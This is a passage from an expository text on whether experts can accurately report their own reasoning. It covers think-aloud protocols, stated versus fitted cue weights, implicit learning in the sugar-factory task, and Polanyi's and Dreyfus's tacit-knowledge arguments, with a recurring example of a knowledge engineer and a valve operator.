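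*k* + ½(1 − *k*) = 0.718, which gives *k* = 0.436.

They knew the right pile on about 44% of trials, slightly less often than they stated a correct rule. Dulany and O'Connell, who made this correction, also repeated the experiment. In only 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would.

Part of this very high consistency may come from the procedure. A person who has just announced a rule has a reason to follow it, even if he would not have used it when working silently.

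### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about themselves, including what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that their model places exactly these things in short-term memory. They thought they disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson only about whether people are also aware of their mental processes as they happen.

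Ericsson and Simon explained most of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson had collected by saying that people had been asked for information they had never heeded. The experimenters who gave electric shocks asked people why they had taken more than average. People couldn't remember the answer because they hadn't been comparing themselves with the average while deciding whether to stop. Readers of the Updike scene had to say how they would have reacted without a passage that they had read, and they had no memory of that either. In other studies, people had to summarise what they had done over many trials. Often the interviewer also waited too long, or put so much background into the question that people could work out an answer without remembering anything. Since guessing takes less effort than searching long-term memory, Ericsson and Simon would expect people to guess unless the interviewer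 explicitly asked them to recall.

Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's two-cord experiment and pointed out a less often mentioned result, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint of the swaying cord. They argued that when people solved it in a single step, the sight of the cord either led to the solution by direct recognition or stayed in short-term memory too briefly to be reported. This fits their model well, but the people who reported the hint may still have inferred its influence rather than remembered it, as those who credited Maier's useless hint seem to have done.

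Research on linked word pairs gives better support. People who have learned to pair A with B, and then B with C, learn to pair A with C unusually fast. In the early studies, the experimenters chatted to people afterwards, found that nobody mentioned the B items, and concluded that the link was unconscious. Dean and Martin (1966) instead showed people each A item again and asked exactly what came to mind. Most reported using at least one B item, and the extra speed seemed to come from the cases where people reported the link. Nisbett and Wilson asked students who said "Tide" after learning "ocean-moon" to explain their answer. The students might have mentioned the word pair more often if asked what had been going through their minds.

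Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review provide little information about what people were attending to, and that they could only speculate about it. This limits their whole reply, because an investigator could say of any wrong report that the person never attended to the information in question. To support that explanation, the investigator needs separate evidence of what the person attended to, such as a record of their eye movements or the protocols of other people doing the same task.

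### How to take a protocol

The audience for this advice included knowledge engineers. *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide by van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), has a section on building knowledge-based systems, a broader term that includes expert systems.

The investigator first has to choose a task that brings out experts' skill in a setting where they can talk freely. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, observe that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis at the bedside would frighten or confuse the patient, so investigators give doctors written cases instead. De Groot asked chess masters to find the best move in positions from unfamiliar games, and later studies confirmed that success at this task correlates closely with tournament skill.

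The expert then needs practice at talking without explaining. Most people, especially students, expect to make sense to a listener, so Ericsson and Simon recommend a few simple warm-up tasks. One is multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. A typical protocol includes "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". These fragments don't explain the calculation, but anyone who knows long multiplication can follow them. Six fours are 24, so there is a 2 to carry, and six twos plus 2 make 14. That gives 144, and thirty 24s are 720. The speaker never says "six fours", so the investigator supplies it from an analysis of the ways someone could do the calculation, preferably written before she hears the recording.

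While the expert works, the investigator says as little as possible. Choi and Arguello's moderator just asked people to keep talking when they had been silent for too long. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) used the prompt "Please tell me what you are thinking" about once in fifty trials. They advise against frequent prompts, even neutral ones, because prompting people for a fuller report risks disturbing their work. Asking for reasons is worse, and Russo and colleagues admit that one of their own instructions, which asked people to explain why they had looked where they did, was improper for this reason.

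An engineer can wait until the case is over to question the expert, and should then ask what the expert remembers thinking during it. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during decisions contained more material and revealed more of the steps between first seeing the problem and choosing, while reports made afterwards contained more about the final choice. The engineer could sensibly collect both and keep them separate in her notes.

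Finally, at least two people should classify the statements independently, because someone with a theory can see support for it in almost any statement. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, recorded people answering trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second. Two students who didn't know the hypotheses, and then Byrd, judged whether each speaker had reconsidered his first answer before they learned his final one. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On whether the speaker had given a reason for or against any answer, it was only 0.43. Both figures count as moderate, which suggests that even careful coding of short, simple protocols involves a lot of interpretation.

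Byrd and colleagues also treated a speaker who said only "2nd" as having answered without reflection. That is risky by Duncker's rule, because the speaker may have reconsidered quickly without saying so.

### Does talking change the thinking?

The few early comparisons favoured Ericsson and Simon. In Karpf (1973), 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, though they took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked while looking for proofs in logic with 64 who had worked silently at Yale. Both groups tried essentially the same approaches, including the wrong ones.

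Russo and colleagues designed a stricter test. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: anagrams, adding three three-digit numbers, choosing the better of two gambles, and finding the missing figure in a visual pattern. Each student did one kind in silence, one while thinking aloud, and the other two in silence with a report afterwards. There were 45 test problems of each kind.

| Task | Change in proportion correct when thinking aloud | Change in time |
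|---|---|---|
| Gambles | +.20 | 22% longer |
| Addition | −.14 | 7% longer |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | 44% longer |
| Visual patterns | no reliable change | 7% longer |

The loss in addition is not very surprising, since Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt a task that fills short-term memory. The gamble results are harder for their account to explain. The students had to multiply each prize by its probability, using numbers already in verbal form, so talking should have made no difference. Russo and colleagues suggest that people took fewer shortcuts when they had to do their calculations in front of an experimenter. Talking did not harm performance on visual patterns, although this task had seemed the most likely to suffer because people must translate the patterns into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet predict which tasks talking would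 leave unaffected, and that investigators should check by including a silent group.

Their results are less solid than they look. Each student did each task in only one way, so every comparison is between six people who talked and six others who didn't. They tried to allow for individual differences in their analysis, but six good mental calculators in one group could still have badly distorted the results.

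Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. On a test that half of all participants pass, that correlation would mean that about 48.5% of those who thought aloud passed, compared with 51.5% of those who worked in silence. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence. Every kind of reporting tended to take extra time.

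This is strong evidence that thinking aloud does little harm on average, and that asking for explanations is a different procedure. It is weaker evidence about any particular task, because a gain of 20 points on gambles and a loss of 14 on addition average out to a gain of three, which would look like no effect. Fox and colleagues found no reactivity after allowing for whether tasks were mainly visual, but other differences between tasks could still matter.

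Single studies that find "no difference" need similar care. Byrd and colleagues detected no effect of thinking aloud among 99 people, but a study of that size could easily miss a modest one. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that an investigator who wants to show that thinking aloud is harmless needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test checks whether a difference is too large to blame on chance. In an equivalence test, the investigator decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out one that large. If people who think aloud score one point lower, give or take eight, an ordinary test detects no difference, but the true loss could be nine points. In Godfroid and Spino's own study of people reading English texts, thinking aloud did not affect comprehension but slightly improved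 recognition of new words.

People's scores can also stay the same while their method changes. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* reports an experiment that checked for this by having a computer record every piece of information people looked up. Talking changed how long people took, but not how much they looked up, in what pattern, or how accurate their judgments were.

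Experts appear in very little of this work. Ericsson and Simon describe one exception, an unpublished study by Baranowski in which psychologists made clinical judgments from patients' profiles. All of them judged two series of profiles. During the second, some had to talk, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a profile seemed to need more explanation. Those who talked took two or three times as long. Formulas like the one for the valve operator's ratings, fitted to one series of judgments, also predicted the other series less well for this group than for the silent one. Having to explain themselves had apparently changed how they weighed the evidence. A knowledge engineer who interrupts experts to ask for their reasons may have the same effect.

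### Describing a face

The best-known objection to collecting verbal reports comes from experiments on verbal overshadowing. People who describe a face in detail after seeing it are sometimes worse at recognising it later than people who never described it. Putting the face into words seems to interfere with a memory that was not verbal.

In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) replied that these people were not thinking aloud. They had been told to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for a full five minutes. Few people would think about a face that way unprompted, so Ericsson blames the prescribed description rather than the speaking. An older experiment by Freund also suggests that required description can alter memory, though in that case describing a *scene* made people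 better at recognising it.

The reply is a good defence of thinking aloud, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to learn from an expert who judges by eye. A weld inspector may say almost nothing while he works, because he just sees that a weld is bad. The obvious remedy is to ask him to describe a bad weld in full detail, but that is very close to the instruction that made people worse at recognising faces.

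### Harmless talk can still be uninformative

Even if talking doesn't affect a person's performance, his words may not describe his thinking. Ericsson and Simon mention a study in which teenagers sang "la, la" while taking a reasoning test. They did as well, and as quickly, as others who were told to describe the figures to themselves in silence. By this comparison, the singing was harmless, but it didn't describe how they solved the problems. The valve operator could likewise recite the 80 percent rule without changing when he shuts the valve.

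Russo and colleagues thought it was nearly impossible to test whether a report was accurate without a second record of the person's thinking made at the same time. They could still compare reports given during a task with reports given afterward. On a visual problem, students who reported afterward with only their answer in front of them made 4.6 statements on average, compared with 17.7 from students who thought aloud, which suggests that the first group had forgotten some of their thinking. On an addition problem, students who reported afterward and could see the sum again made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from those who thought aloud. The first group may have worked through the sum again and reported that. But addition is also the task in which talking competes most with remembering, so the students who thought aloud may have left steps out. Neither kind of report can therefore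 be used as the standard for judging the other.

The best evidence that a verbal report is accurate is therefore that it agrees with something the speaker had no need to match, such as the time he takes on each step of a sum. Researchers can seldom check reports of expert work this strictly, since there may be no agreed list of the ways to decide that a tank is in trouble.

### What each side predicts

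In 1998 Ericsson and Simon described thinking aloud as a central and indispensable method. They cited three articles as evidence of its acceptance, including one by Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, in *Psychological Science* (1994). The two sides had never disagreed about procedure as much as the titles of their publications suggest, and their remaining dispute was mostly about how much a list of thoughts reveals.

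Suppose the operator says, "Seventy. Pump's rough. Shut it." Nisbett and Wilson would say that he is reporting contents of his mind but has not observed what connects them. Ericsson and Simon would use the sequence to choose between models, since a model based only on the level would not account for his remark about the pump. On either view, the knowledge engineer can use his words to decide what conditions to put in her rules. But she would be inferring the rule "if the pump is rough, shut the feed", since he didn't state it. He may have noticed the pump and shut the valve for another reason, so she still has to test the rule on other cases.

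The table applies each account to questions she might ask. Nisbett and Wilson didn't test thinking aloud, so the first entry in their column follows from what they say people can know.

| Request to the expert | Nisbett and Wilson | Ericsson and Simon | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say what you're thinking as you work." | He can report his attention, plans and intermediate results, but not the process. | He gives an incomplete but usable record, from which an investigator can infer the process. | They agree on what he can report, but conflict on how much it reveals about the process. |
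| "What do you remember thinking just now?" | He may recall intermediate results, and fill the gaps with theory. | He can recall much of what he heeded if the task was short and the question comes at once. | They agree that gaps are likely, but Ericsson and Simon expect more real memory. |
| "Why did you shut the valve?" | He offers a plausible cause, and is right if the real cause is an obvious one. | He remembers the reason if he had it in mind, and otherwise infers one. | They agree that he may be guessing, but conflict on whether a correct answer can come from memory of the process. |
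| "How much did the pressure affect you?" | He does no better than a colleague's guess, unless he has private knowledge that helps. | He has to infer the answer unless he consciously weighed the pressure. | They mostly agree. |
| "What rules do you follow?" | He is fairly accurate if his trade has clear rules and he uses them. | He may be recalling a procedure, generalising from cases or saying how the job ought to be done. | They agree that a correct rule is no proof that he observed himself using it. |
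| "What would you have done if the pump had been quiet?" | He applies a theory about what people do. | He has no memory to consult, so he must infer an answer. | They agree. |

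## Do experts know how much weight they give each piece of evidence?

Both sides in the dispute doubted that the valve operator could say how much the pressure had influenced his decision. But a knowledge engineer may still need to know, because two readings often conflict and her program has to favour one.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, describes two kinds of expert who are hard to learn from. The first kind gives little explanation. When a radiologist famous for his diagnoses was asked why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a tumour, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" The second kind lists dozens of factors and explains each in detail, but may not use those factors as they describe. Policy capturing can be tried on both kinds because it estimates the weight an expert gives each factor from the expert's judgments alone.

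### Two tanks

A researcher can extend the formula for the valve operator's ratings to any number *k* of cues, or pieces of evidence:

*J* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

*J* is the judgment and each *x* is the value of a cue. After fitting the *b*s, the researcher asks the expert to divide 100 points among the cues to show how much each one mattered, and compares these stated weights with the fitted ones.

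Suppose the operator rates how urgently each of sixty simulated tanks needs attention, based on its level, rate of climb and pressure, each scored from 0 to 10. He says he gives these weights of .50, .30 and .20. The weights fitted to his ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, are .75, .20 and .05. Now two new tanks need attention at once.

| Tank | Level | Rate of climb | Pressure | Urgency by stated weights | Urgency by fitted weights |
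|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 |

Tank A scores .50 × 8 + .30 × 2 + .20 × 2 = 5.0 with the stated weights and .75 × 8 + .20 × 2 + .05 × 2 = 6.5 with the fitted weights. A program using the stated weights would send someone to tank B first, but the operator would probably go to A first.

The engineer might not discover this for some time. If the three readings vary independently and by similar amounts, the two sets of scores correlate at .93. If the readings also follow a bell curve, the two policies rank a random pair of tanks in opposite orders only about one time in eight.

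### Judges, brokers and their 100 points

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked two people to judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine items of information, and to judge them all again several days later. A weighted sum of the items correlated .948 with Judge 15's ratings and .829 with Judge 18's. Each judge was somewhat inconsistent, with first and second ratings that correlated .876 for Judge 15 and .836 for Judge 18. The usual correction for this divides the weighted sum's correlation by the square root of the correlation between the judge's two sets of ratings, which gives slightly over 1 for Judge 15 and .907 for Judge 18. The weighted sum therefore accounted for practically all the consistent variation in Judge 15's ratings and about 82% of it in Judge 18's.

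Judge 18's points agreed closely with the fitted weights, while Judge 15's were further off, mainly on three of the nine items. Two judges are too few to establish a pattern, but a judge can evidently follow a simple policy, as Judge 15 did, without being able to state it accurately.

Hoffman also discusses a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said he looked for an overall pattern. He said, for example, that he considered some scores in pairs, and that one pair mattered only when both scores were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and emphasised extreme ones. It correlated .88 with D's ratings, but a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at .91. D had also given the pairs too many points. Hoffman suggested that perhaps "one likes to think of himself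 as being more complex than he actually is", but admitted that generalising from one man might be reckless.

The algebra may have been at fault too. D had said that for a high rating he generally wanted at least two of three particular scores to be well above average. This rule counts scores over a threshold, but Hoffman's formula replaced it with smooth curves.

Slovic's results were more favorable to the expert. He recruited two stockbrokers with about three years' experience each. Broker A chose eleven facts that he would want before recommending a stock, including its dividend yield and the company's near-term prospects. Slovic gave each fact only two values, such as high or low, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 different companies. He picked a balanced set of 128. Each broker spent about ten hours rating all 128 on a nine-point scale, from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation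 to buy.

Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including each of the eleven facts, yet five had no detectable effect on his average rating. Slovic also tested for combinations and found that four of those five mattered together with other facts. Only the number of shares outstanding had no detectable effect, either on average or in combination. A high yield, for example, raised Broker A's rating when profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising, so on average it seemed to have almost no effect. A plain weighted sum would miss such combinations and suggest that he had made up all five reasons.

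Slovic showed Broker A a graph of this pattern and asked him the reason for it. Broker A said that a high yield compensates for poor earnings, whereas a growing company that pays out a lot may be investing too little. This is sensible, but he said it after seeing the graph, and Nisbett and Wilson would say that any good broker could have explained the pattern.

Broker A's 100 points are harder to explain as a recital of his trade's shared theory. They came extremely close to one measure of how much each fact had affected his ratings, while Broker B's were less accurate. The two men thought they had similar approaches, but their ratings correlated at only .32 and they relied on quite different facts. If Broker A had only recited a shared theory, his points should have fitted Broker B's ratings about as well as his own. He may still have inferred them from something he knew about himself. He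 considered himself a "technical analyst", a broker who relies especially on price and volume charts, and he did use the charts more than Broker B.

In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) studied investment experts again, but cautioned that the sample and cases were so limited that the experiment should be treated as an illustration of the method. Slovic and Lichtenstein had reviewed the research on stated weights in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor, because every study that compared stated weights with those inferred from people's judgments had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson cited the same evidence in favour of clinical psychologists' and stockbrokers' self-insight, because almost every study had also found some agreement.

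An expert's stated weights can partly agree with the fitted weights and still produce a wrong answer. The operator's stated weights rank the three readings in the right order, but the program picks the wrong tank when it uses them.

### What does "important" mean?

Slovic compared the brokers' points with two measures of importance, which gave very different results. The first is how much a broker's rating changes when one fact about a company changes. Changing a company's near-term prospects from poor to good raised Broker A's rating by 2.17 points on average, while changing its support trend, which tracks the recent low points in its share price, raised it by 0.45. By this measure, prospects mattered about five times as much. The second measure is the share of the variation in his ratings that each fact accounts for, which depends on the square of the change. Prospects accounted for 33.4%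 and support trend for 1.5%, so by this measure prospects mattered about 22 times as much.

Both brokers' points were far from the second measure. Slovic argued that if experts ought to have some insight into their own weights, the first measure must be the better one. This is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but because it assumes that experts have some insight, the match between Broker A's points and the first measure is weaker evidence that he had any.

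The choice of measure also affects how complex an expert's reasoning appears. Combinations of facts accounted for 7% of the variation in Broker A's ratings, but 27% of the total effects when Slovic added up the sizes of the changes. Hoffman judged Psychologist D by variation alone, so D's reasoning may have been more complex than Hoffman's remark implies.

The share of variation also depends on which cases the expert sees. Suppose a drug allergy and a common symptom each change a doctor's rating by five points. If a fraction *p* of patients have a feature, it produces a variance of 25 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is 6.25 for a symptom that half the patients have and about 0.25 for an allergy that one in a hundred has. If the doctor gave the two equal points, he would be right about how much each changes his rating, even though the symptom accounts for about 25 times as much of the variation.

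When asked how much a piece of information influences them, doctors may also think of what they look at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 30 British family doctors chose what information to see before deciding on a prescription. Their ratings of each item's influence resembled their pattern of choosing information but not the fitted weights. The study suggests that doctors know how much they attend to information. Ericsson and Simon would expect this, because people remember what they attend to. A doctor who checks every patient for allergies will remember checking, even if he rarely finds one.

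### When the fitted weights are wrong

Fitted weights are themselves estimates, though researchers often treat them as the truth and test the stated weights against them. The estimates can be poor when cues are correlated. If rate and pressure correlate at .95, the margin of error on each of their weights is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The engineer then learns about as much about the two weights from sixty cases as she would from six with uncorrelated readings. She might fit quite different weights to the operator's next sixty judgments, even if he weighed the readings exactly as before.

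Slovic's balanced set of companies avoided this problem, because every fact varied independently of the others. But invented cases can contain combinations of facts that an expert never meets at work. Slovic asked Broker A about this beforehand, and the broker didn't think any combination would make a company seem unreal.

Hoffman worried about a different effect of correlated cues. Suppose the first cue correlates .40 with the judgments, the second correlates 0 with them, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Regression then gives the first a standardised weight of .80 and the second −.566. Hoffman objected that the second cue would get this large weight even if the judge had never seen it. He proposed a "relative weight" instead:

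*w*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / *R*²

Here *β*ᵢ is the cue's standardised regression weight, *r*ᵢ is its correlation with the judgments, and *R* is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the judgments. In this example *R*² is .32, so the first cue's relative weight is .80 × .40 / .32 = 1, and the second's is 0.

A weight of zero is correct if the judge ignored the cue, but Hoffman's measure can also give zero weight to a cue the judge used. Suppose an operator judges the level of liquid in a tank from the liquid's temperature and a gauge that reads too high when the liquid is hot. If he knows about this error, he will subtract something from the reading when the tank is hot. Because he makes this correction, his judgments may have no correlation with temperature. Hoffman's measure would then give temperature no weight, even though he could truthfully say that he takes it into account.

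### Recognising one's own policy

Dividing 100 points is an odd task, and people may know more about their policies than they can express this way. Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested recognition instead in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. They fitted a policy to each person's judgments, then showed everyone a set of policies and asked them to find their own. They found that people could do this, so the poor match between stated and fitted weights probably understates how well people know their own policies.

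It is less clear how experts know the weights they use. Someone who remembers that he never cares about salary can rule out every policy that gives salary a large weight, without having observed how he weighs the evidence. Nisbett and Wilson could count this as private knowledge of the content of his mind. Recognition also has limited use for a knowledge engineer, because she has to fit the policies before the expert can choose between them.

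In another experiment in the report on family doctors, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one fitted to their decisions. If the stated policies had come from special insight into their own reasoning, the doctors should have recognised them more easily than the fitted ones.

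### A formula that predicts may not describe

Hoffman called a fitted formula a "paramorphic" representation of judgment, a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can correctly describe how a person's judgments depend on the evidence without showing how the person reached them. Hoffman pointed out that when *X* + *Y* is not negative, it equals √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*), so a judge's ratings can't show which calculation he did, or whether he did either.

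Quite inaccurate weights can also predict well, as the correlation of .93 between the operator's two policies suggests. In 1972, Robyn Dawes suggested something similar about predicting outcomes, such as how a patient will fare, rather than experts' opinions. Weighted sums had predicted outcomes better than human judges, and he thought this might be because *any* weighted sum would, as long as it counted each piece of evidence in the right direction.

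Slovic mentions work in which Kleinmuntz asked clinical psychologists and neurologists to think aloud as they made diagnoses, then built programs from the recordings. These programs were complicated trees of questions, whereas researchers who fitted formulas to experts' judgments usually found that a simple sum was enough. Slovic thought it was unclear whether experts reason simply or the formulas had missed the complexity of their reasoning.

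### What the engineer can infer

The operator may be right about his reasoning even if his stated weights differ from the fitted ones. The engineer should first have him rate some tanks twice, since no formula can recover stable weights from erratic ratings. She should also test the formula on tanks she didn't use to fit it, and ask him a question that matches her measure of weight, such as how far his rating would move if the pressure went from its lowest value to its highest. If the formula still predicts his ratings well but his answer is far from the formula's, he is probably wrong about how he made those ratings, unless the readings tended to rise and fall together.

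Even then, she may not want the fitted weights. His stated weights may reflect how he thinks he *should* weigh the evidence, and he may be right. If he neglects pressure because the gauge is awkward to read, a program fitted to his decisions will also give pressure too little weight.

She can learn more by showing him tanks A and B, because the two policies rank them differently. If he goes to A, she can tell him that his own weights put B first, and ask whether he wants to change the weights or the decision. If he goes to B, the formula leaves something out. Perhaps he treats a fast climb at high pressure as an emergency whatever the level. In that case she needs an if-then rule, which she might get from him or from an algorithm that learns rules from his decisions.

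## Does practice make expert knowledge harder to put into words?

An experienced valve operator may once have been able to explain his skill and lost that ability with practice. In his first week he perhaps checked the gauge against the manual every few seconds, but now he reaches for the valve without thinking first. Or he may never have been able to explain it, because he learned from hundreds of fills how a tank looks and sounds when something is wrong. Some philosophers go further and say that nobody could write down what he knows as rules, however closely they watched him.

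People often treat these claims as one under the term "tacit knowledge", which means knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully state. But a knowledge engineer should respond to each claim differently. If the operator could once explain his skill but no longer can, she can look for the explanation in the manual or ask a trainee. If he learned from cases, she can collect cases. If no rules could capture his skill, she should not be building an expert system.

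Doubts about experts' explanations are much older than expert systems. Ericsson mentions in *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought* that Alfred Binet questioned them in 1893, after finding that some experts' reports were inconsistent with others'. This inconsistency alone proves little, since two experts may work differently, as Slovic's two stockbrokers did.

### Steps that practice hides

Ericsson and Simon compared practice to compiling a computer program. An interpreter runs a program one instruction at a time, so someone who stops it halfway can see which line it has reached and its results so far. A compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand, which makes it run much faster, but the steps are no longer in a form that anyone can easily inspect. Ericsson and Simon thought that practice typically makes a mental process about ten times as fast, and that its intermediate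 steps stop passing through short-term memory, so the expert can't report them.

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson explained how practice might make knowledge harder to put into words. On his account, a learner must at first recall facts in order to use them. A new operator recalls that the limit for this tank is 80 percent, reads the gauge, compares the two numbers, and remembers that a tank over its limit needs its feed shut. Practice merges these steps into a single rule that contains the limit: "if the gauge reads over 80, shut the feed." The operator no longer has to recall the limit, so he has no thought about it to report.

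The merged step is still an if-then rule, and Anderson wrote such rules into computer simulations of human learning. So an expert may be unable to say how he does something even though a program could do it his way. Arguments about tacit knowledge often mistakenly treat an expert's inability to explain what he does as evidence that no rules exist.

If the operator's steps have become automatic, the engineer may learn more by having him work on an unfamiliar tank, where he has to slow down and think. She could also ask someone halfway through training, though the trainee's steps may differ from those the operator's skill developed from. The manual is a riskier source, because practice may have changed the operator's procedure since he learned it.

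Anderson's account also assumes that a skill begins as knowledge of facts. That is plausible for long multiplication, but probably nobody told the operator what a failing pump sounds like.

### The sugar factory

To see whether people can learn a skill without ever having a rule to state, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run simulated systems on a computer. In one, they managed a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. Nobody told them that the factory obeyed this equation:

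*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

Here *P*ₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and *W*ₜ is the workforce in hundreds. Each ranges from 1 to 12. Suppose the previous output was 6,000 tons and the manager employs 700 workers. The factory makes 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. If the workforce stays the same, the next outputs are 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and then 8,000 again. On two-thirds of trials, the computer also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons. The goal is 9,000 tons, and outputs from 8,000 to 10,000 count as on target.

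Someone who knew the equation would find the workforce by adding 9 to the last output and halving the result. If the random shifts go up as often as down, they would hit the target in about 25 of 30 trials. A manager who picked numbers at random would average three or four.

Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud while they practised. Talking aloud made no difference by itself. Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the systems best tended to answer the questions worst. Other psychologists took this as a sign of two separate ways of learning, one deliberate and reportable and the other passive and hard to report.

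Buchner, Funke and Berry, who was one of the original experimenters, gave a simpler explanation for that last result in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (1995). A typical question gave the current output and a new workforce and asked what the factory would produce next. There are 144 combinations of output and workforce. A good manager, who keeps output near 9,000 tons, sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while a bad manager's output varies more and takes in more of the 144. The questions were drawn from the whole range, so they favoured the bad manager.

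Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students, who were on target in an average of 7.6 of their first 30 trials and 9.1 of their second 30, a gain that could have been due to chance. They averaged five right answers on twelve questions, where guessing would give about three. Students who controlled the factory better had met fewer different combinations, and those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly. This explains the odd finding that good managers did worse on the questions. It may also help explain why practice didn't improve people's answers, since more trials near the target mostly repeat combinations they have already seen.

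### Did the questions miss what people knew?

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for concluding that people have learned something without being aware of it. The test must measure awareness of the information people are actually using, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all their relevant conscious knowledge.

An older experiment shows how a test can fail the first condition. The experimenter said "umhmm" whenever people said a plural noun, and they began to say more plural nouns without being able to report the rule. Dulany (1961) found that they were following a different rule, which was to keep naming things in the same category. Someone who heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also plural. These people knew the rule they were following, but the experimenters had asked about a different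 one.

Shanks and St. John suspected much the same of a companion task in Berry and Broadbent's study, in which people tried to get a computer "person" to be friendly. People may have learned separate responses, like "when the output is 6,000, hire 700" in the sugar factory. Those responses would help them control the system but not answer questions about its structure. They might have been able to report the responses if asked. Telling them the equation would help them answer the questions but wouldn't teach them the responses.

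This is only a possibility, since nobody had asked the participants for such responses. But work on artificial grammars supports it. People memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They do better than chance but can't state the rules. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed that people recognised the letter pairs they had seen, rating only 3 of 25 old pairs as less familiar than any new pair. Knowledge of the pairs was enough to explain most of their judgments. People had no grammar to report, but they could show what they knew when asked about letter pairs.

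The form of the question also affects the second condition. Dienes and colleagues (1991) gave people part of a string and asked which letters could come next, which revealed more than asking for a free description. Similarly, a knowledge engineer might learn more by stopping a simulated fill halfway and asking the operator what he would do now than by asking him for his rules.

Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had convincingly shown learning without awareness, but that people learn in two ways, by working out rules and by memorising cases. Their standard for awareness is generous because it counts knowledge as conscious even if people can show it only when prompted. A defender of unconscious learning could reply that someone may choose the right letter on a hunch. Either way, an expert who learned from cases may have no general rule to give the engineer.

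### Polanyi's cyclist

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known case that some knowledge resists words altogether. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he discussed how a cyclist stays upright. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider steers towards that side, and the curve holds him up. In a steady turn, the radius of the curve depends on his speed *v*, his angle of lean *θ* and the strength of gravity *g*:

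*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres a second has to turn with a radius of about 29 metres to stay balanced. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres, so the turn is four times as sharp. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula that relates speed, lean and radius, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

Polanyi also thought that attending to the details of a skill can spoil it, as when a pianist starts to watch her fingers. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he considered a witness who can't describe a face but can assemble a good likeness from a police collection of noses and mouths. He allowed that the likeness communicates much of what the witness knows, but the witness can't say how he matches the nose he remembers with one in the collection. On this view, using any rule takes some skill that isn't contained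 in the rule.

The cyclist example shows that a person can behave as a rule describes without being able to state it, and that being able to state it doesn't give anyone the skill. A machine can still use the rule, and engineers have since built robots that balance on bicycles by calculation. These robots need no further skill to apply the formula, because their builders have wired the sensors to the steering. Polanyi's point about matching poses a bigger problem for an expert system. A program can't apply the rule "if the pump sounds rough, shut the feed" until someone specifies what counts as rough, and the operator may be the only person who can.

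### Five stages, and a chess master doing sums

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, used this sort of argument against expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages in learning a skill.

| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about things anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed |
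| Advanced beginner | Also uses signs learned from experience | Changes gear by the sound of the engine |
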